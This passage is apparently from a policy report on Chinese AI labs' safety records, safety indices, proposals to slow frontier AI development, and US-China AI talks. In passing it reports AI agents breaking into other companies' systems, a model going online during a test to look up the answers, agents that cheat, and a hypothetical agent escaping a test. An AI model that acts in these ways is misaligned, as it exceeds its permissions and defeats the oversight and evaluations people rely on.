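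Two Western companies, Elon Musk's xAI and France's Mistral, also got an F, with scores of 0.65 and 0.33. All six Western and Chinese companies in the comparison did badly on existential safety, where the best grade was a D+ and the three Chinese companies got an F.

### Do such scores reward paperwork?

The main objection to the index is that it measures what companies publish, especially in English, more than how safely they behave. For example, the institute scored each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on each of 29 points, and gave 0 wherever it found no information. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Alibaba 0.5, and DeepSeek and Zhipu 0. A Chinese company could have a good internal policy and still score 0. The safety tests that DeepSeek reportedly ran but never published were also unlikely to help its grade.

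The grades give this objection some support. The three Western labs scored on average about 2.3 points higher than the three Chinese companies in risk assessment, which depends heavily on published evidence. In current harms, where tests of the models count for more, the lead was only about 0.9 points, and Zhipu and Alibaba were one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Some of the indicators also reflect the institute's own views. One is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, part of a campaign the institute organised, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Another is whether a company stops users from removing safeguards through further training, which a developer that publishes weights can hardly do.

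The institute has tried to be fair to Chinese companies. It gave the reviewers an explanation of Chinese regulation, and the panel included Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Companies could also use a survey to describe practices they had not published. Google did this for its whistleblowing policy and scored almost as well as Anthropic. Zhipu answered the survey but skipped the whistleblowing section. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond.

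Language is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Mistral publishes widely in English and still came last. Rewarding publication also makes sense, because outsiders can't hold a company to a rule they have never seen. The earlier version of Anthropic's promise to pause was public, which is the only reason critics could show that the company had weakened it.

The index is therefore better evidence of how far outsiders can hold a company to account than of how dangerous its models are. It is also partly out of date for China, because its evidence predates the main safety measures of 2026 at ByteDance, Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek. DeepSeek's December framework should raise the company's F grade for safety frameworks in the next edition, unless the reviewers find it very weak.

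#### The AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used AI agents rather than companies. It records 45 pieces of information about each agent, using public documents available by the end of 2025. It lists a published safety framework for only one of the five agents from developers incorporated in China.

With only five agents, finding one missed document would raise the result from 20 to 40 per cent. The researchers did not test the agents, and they distinguished "none found" from confirmed absence. They consulted two experts on the Chinese industry to reduce the risk of missing Chinese products, and one of the researchers works at Concordia AI. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four sent substantial comments.

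Western developers also did poorly. Across all 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries, or 56 per cent. Only four agents came with safety tests of the agent itself. Nearly all of the 30 ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so even when a model is well documented, the maker of a product that uses it may publish almost nothing about the product's safety.

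## Would Chinese companies join a slowdown?

No leading Chinese AI company appears to have endorsed the 2026 proposals to slow AI development, and none is likely to slow down alone. Beijing could order them all to slow down, but it sees American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. The Chinese and American governments have so far agreed only to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents.

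### What the proposals assume about China

The proposals followed the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and at least one other company. OpenAI paused its training, and Sam Altman said the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted the means to slow down if necessary, not an immediate slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The request assumes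 that other countries, above all China, would eventually take part.

Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown to begin. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that AI had started to speed up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that safety work needed time to keep up. He proposed three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees.
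2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, and find ways to check that they comply.

China comes in at the third step, and the offer is unattractive because a Chinese company that accepted it would be agreeing to stay behind. Amodei wanted the United States to keep restricting chip sales to China, and wrote that companies could pace development "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI".

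In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejected a complete pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He proposed US legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. He still wanted both coordination with China and export controls.

OpenAI made a different proposal on 30 November. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, AI labs would agree on the limits and have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

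A shared ceiling on capability would suit Chinese companies better than a shared limit on the speed of progress, because a company that is behind could keep going at full speed until it reached the ceiling. A ceiling might also be easier to check in China. OpenAI suggested measuring capability by how well a model predicts text, and anyone can test that on an open-weight model. But outsiders could run the test only after the company had published the model, which might already be over the ceiling by then.

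### How much time could a US lead buy?

A common objection to a slowdown is that Chinese companies would keep working while American ones waited. Leavy (2026) raises it in the title of *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. President Trump made a similar point, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", when he played down the calls for a slowdown.

Anthropic argued in May 2026 that a large lead in AI would give the United States time to work on safety and a stronger negotiating position. It said that democracies had far more computing power, and that better enforcement of chip controls and less distillation could put them 12 to 24 months ahead.

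If Chinese companies keep their present speed, the most time US labs can gain for safety work by slowing down, before they lose their lead, is the length of that lead. Suppose the lead is seven months. If the US labs slow to half speed, the gap shrinks by half a month every month, and the Chinese companies draw level after 14 months. By then the US labs have made seven months' worth of progress, so they have gained seven months for safety work. If they stop completely, the Chinese companies draw level after seven months, and the gain is again seven months.

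| US lead at the start | Time gained if Chinese companies keep their speed | Time gained if they slow to three-quarters speed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 18 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months |

The last column assumes that US labs go at half speed. Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two", but most recent estimates of the lead are between four and nine months. So US labs alone couldn't gain that much time without letting Chinese companies catch up, unless their unreleased models are much further ahead than their public ones. A single wait of 60 to 90 days is shorter than even the lowest of those estimates, so it wouldn't erase the lead, but three or four in a row could.

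Ordinary safety rules cost much less than a slowdown. Astral Codex Ten's November 2025 essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the testing then under discussion would add about 0.1 per cent to the cost of training a model, or 1 per cent including staff time and delays. This is a good answer to people who oppose all safety rules because of competition with China. It doesn't settle the dispute about a slowdown, because a slowdown is meant to delay development.

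### Would Chinese companies slow down anyway?

Another argument for restraint is that a slowdown by US labs would also slow Chinese companies, because they follow the US labs so closely. Followers save time by distilling stronger models and copying methods that others have shown to work. If US labs stopped releasing better models, Chinese companies would have less to learn from.

The evidence supports part of this argument. Zhipu and Moonshot may have to delay their next models because of chip limits and new protections against distillation. But during a US slowdown, Chinese companies could keep learning from existing US models until they had nearly caught up. The slowdown would therefore do more to stop them from pulling ahead than to keep them behind.

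Some Chinese companies would barely be affected. ByteDance says it doesn't distil other companies' models, and Moonshot developed several of Kimi K3's main design changes itself. Computing power is a more general limit. The biggest US technology groups spend several times as much on AI as their Chinese equivalents, so a Chinese company that caught up could still struggle to take the lead.

Chip controls preserve that advantage, but they also make Beijing less willing to cooperate. A former Biden administration official recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that China first gave proposals for AI talks "a cold shoulder", partly because of export controls. McGuire argues instead, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, that Beijing won't negotiate on safety in good faith and that only maximum pressure through export controls can change its position. Beijing eventually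 agreed to talk while the controls were in force, so they don't rule out a dialogue. The official thought China agreed because it wanted to show leadership and saw little downside, not because the pressure had worked.

### Is talk of a race the real danger?

Some critics think the fear of losing to China is more dangerous than the prospect itself. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, bases this argument on the security dilemma, in which one country builds up its power because it feels threatened, its rival sees that as a threat and does the same, and both end up less safe.

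Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says that US companies have promoted the idea of a race because it helps them. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen used the threat of Chinese domination as an argument against safety regulation.

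In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a small lead in AI models would turn into military dominance when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks how China would react if the United States tried to get an overwhelming advantage, and why anyone should assume that the US government could control an AI powerful enough to make everything else irrelevant.

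Beijing's response to Amodei suggests the critics are right about how such language sounds in China. But softer language in Washington would not end the race, because Chinese companies are also competing with one another.

### How Beijing responded

Amodei warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be very dangerous, and not only for Americans. Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together on AI (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*).

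China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). In the state newspaper Global Times, technology commentator Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead, and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Both points are fair, but neither shows that Amodei is wrong about the risks.

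Chinese officials do discuss serious risks from AI. On the weekend of Amodei's essay, China's minister of state security published an article that named six risks, including a threat to the security of the political regime, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that nobody in China talks about an AI apocalypse, but he opposed the slowdown and has a commercial interest in selling chips.

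In his speech at WAIC in July 2026, Xi Jinping made his first known reference to loss of control specifically over AI, as Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in DigiChina's *Forum*. She cautions that "control" has several meanings in Chinese policy, including political control and a preference for domestic technology. When Xi says that people must control AI, he may therefore mean something broader than Western safety researchers do. He reaffirmed his support for open-source AI in the same speech, so he was not asking companies to hold back.

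Another contributor, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, says Chinese officials treated the safety of general-purpose models as a distant problem while China's models lagged, and began to take it more seriously as those models approached the frontier. If she is right, Beijing's interest in a slowdown may grow as the US lead shrinks.

### Are Chinese models advanced enough to be dangerous?

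Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairs, gave the clearest answer from a Chinese company. On 17 September a journalist asked him about the American calls for a slowdown. He wondered whether Chinese AI was powerful enough to encounter the same risks, according to Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet to see frontier risks* (2026). He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" so that they could "also feel the risks".

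Huawei later published the exchange. IT之家 reports that Xu said outsiders can follow the progress of China's mostly open models, whereas perhaps only the makers of American models understand them. He also said that companies had to balance development with managing its risks. *‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026) reports that an Oxford researcher accepted Xu's premise that Chinese labs can't yet see the dangers US labs describe.

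Xu is partly right, since the most serious known incidents involved US models. But Chinese models already show milder versions of the same problems. Kimi K3, for example, went online during a test to look for the answers, and DeepSeek has published a paper on agents that cheat. Chinese developers can also study the American incidents without building an equally dangerous system. Huawei, which supplies chips to many of them, would profit if they followed Xu's advice.

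Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues that China is further along in recursive self-improvement than many people in the West realise. Thorbecke (2026) writes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that they miss this partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for recursive self-improvement.

Chinese companies' plans and tests fit Qian's argument. Alibaba's Eddie Wu has described self-improving AI as the last stage of his programme, and StepFun has tested its model on AI research tasks. But a model that can do such tasks may still be unable to design and train its successor, and outsiders can't see how much AI is speeding up work inside Chinese laboratories. If Qian is right, an American slowdown without China would be riskier than the public gap suggests, but Chinese companies would also have more reason to want a joint one.

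### What Trump and Xi agreed

The US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the US administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*.

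Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the meeting's three most important achievements, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged both sides to discuss loss of control and how to moderate the speed of development.

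When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xi told Trump that AI "must be kept under human control", but neither side agreed to slow down. Thorbecke points out that such a channel helps only after something has gone wrong, and only if the other side answers. During the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon that crossed the United States, Beijing declined a Pentagon call on a crisis line.

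There was little public sign of progress by early December. Amodei praised the channel in November but still described coordination on safety as something for the United States to pursue. He also mentioned a White House agreement on superintelligence that supports placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, but the agreement is an American initiative and does not bind Chinese developers.

### Could the companies take part?

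The reported agreement gives companies no formal role, although they will usually be the first to know about an incident. If a Chinese AI agent escaped from a test, the developer's engineers would have to notice and tell Chinese officials, who would decide whether to tell Washington. The company might keep quiet to protect its reputation, or officials might do so to protect a national secret. Thorbecke therefore wants companies and researchers in the two countries to be able to exchange safety information directly.

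Officials would struggle to manage without the companies. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, meaning that orders come from people who lack technical knowledge, not from those who know how to test models. It suggests starting with risks that both governments already recognise, such as the misuse of AI to make biological weapons. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) also favours a modest exchange of technical methods. It would keep export controls and open-source policy off the agenda, which would make the talks easier but exclude two of the subjects that matter most to Chinese companies.

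A joint slowdown would need much more than an exchange of information. Each company does best if its rivals slow down and it doesn't, and worst if it slows down alone, so all of them may keep going even if they would prefer that everyone slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The LessWrong post *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) argues that the solution is for each country to be able to check what the other is doing. The US think tank IFP recommends using the dialogue to prepare such checks and write joint guidelines for rapid gains in capability.

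Published weights would help inspectors only a little, because they don't show what a company is currently training. Inspectors would also need to know how many chips each company has and what it uses them for. That would be awkward for companies such as Moonshot, which the White House accuses of using banned chips. Amodei's idea of evaluators with employee-like access would be even harder to arrange. Beijing already restricts its leading researchers' travel, so it is unlikely to let foreigners watch a training run at DeepSeek. Chinese evaluators could do the work, but Beijing would first have to give them the authority to enter the laboratories, and the United States would have to trust their reports.
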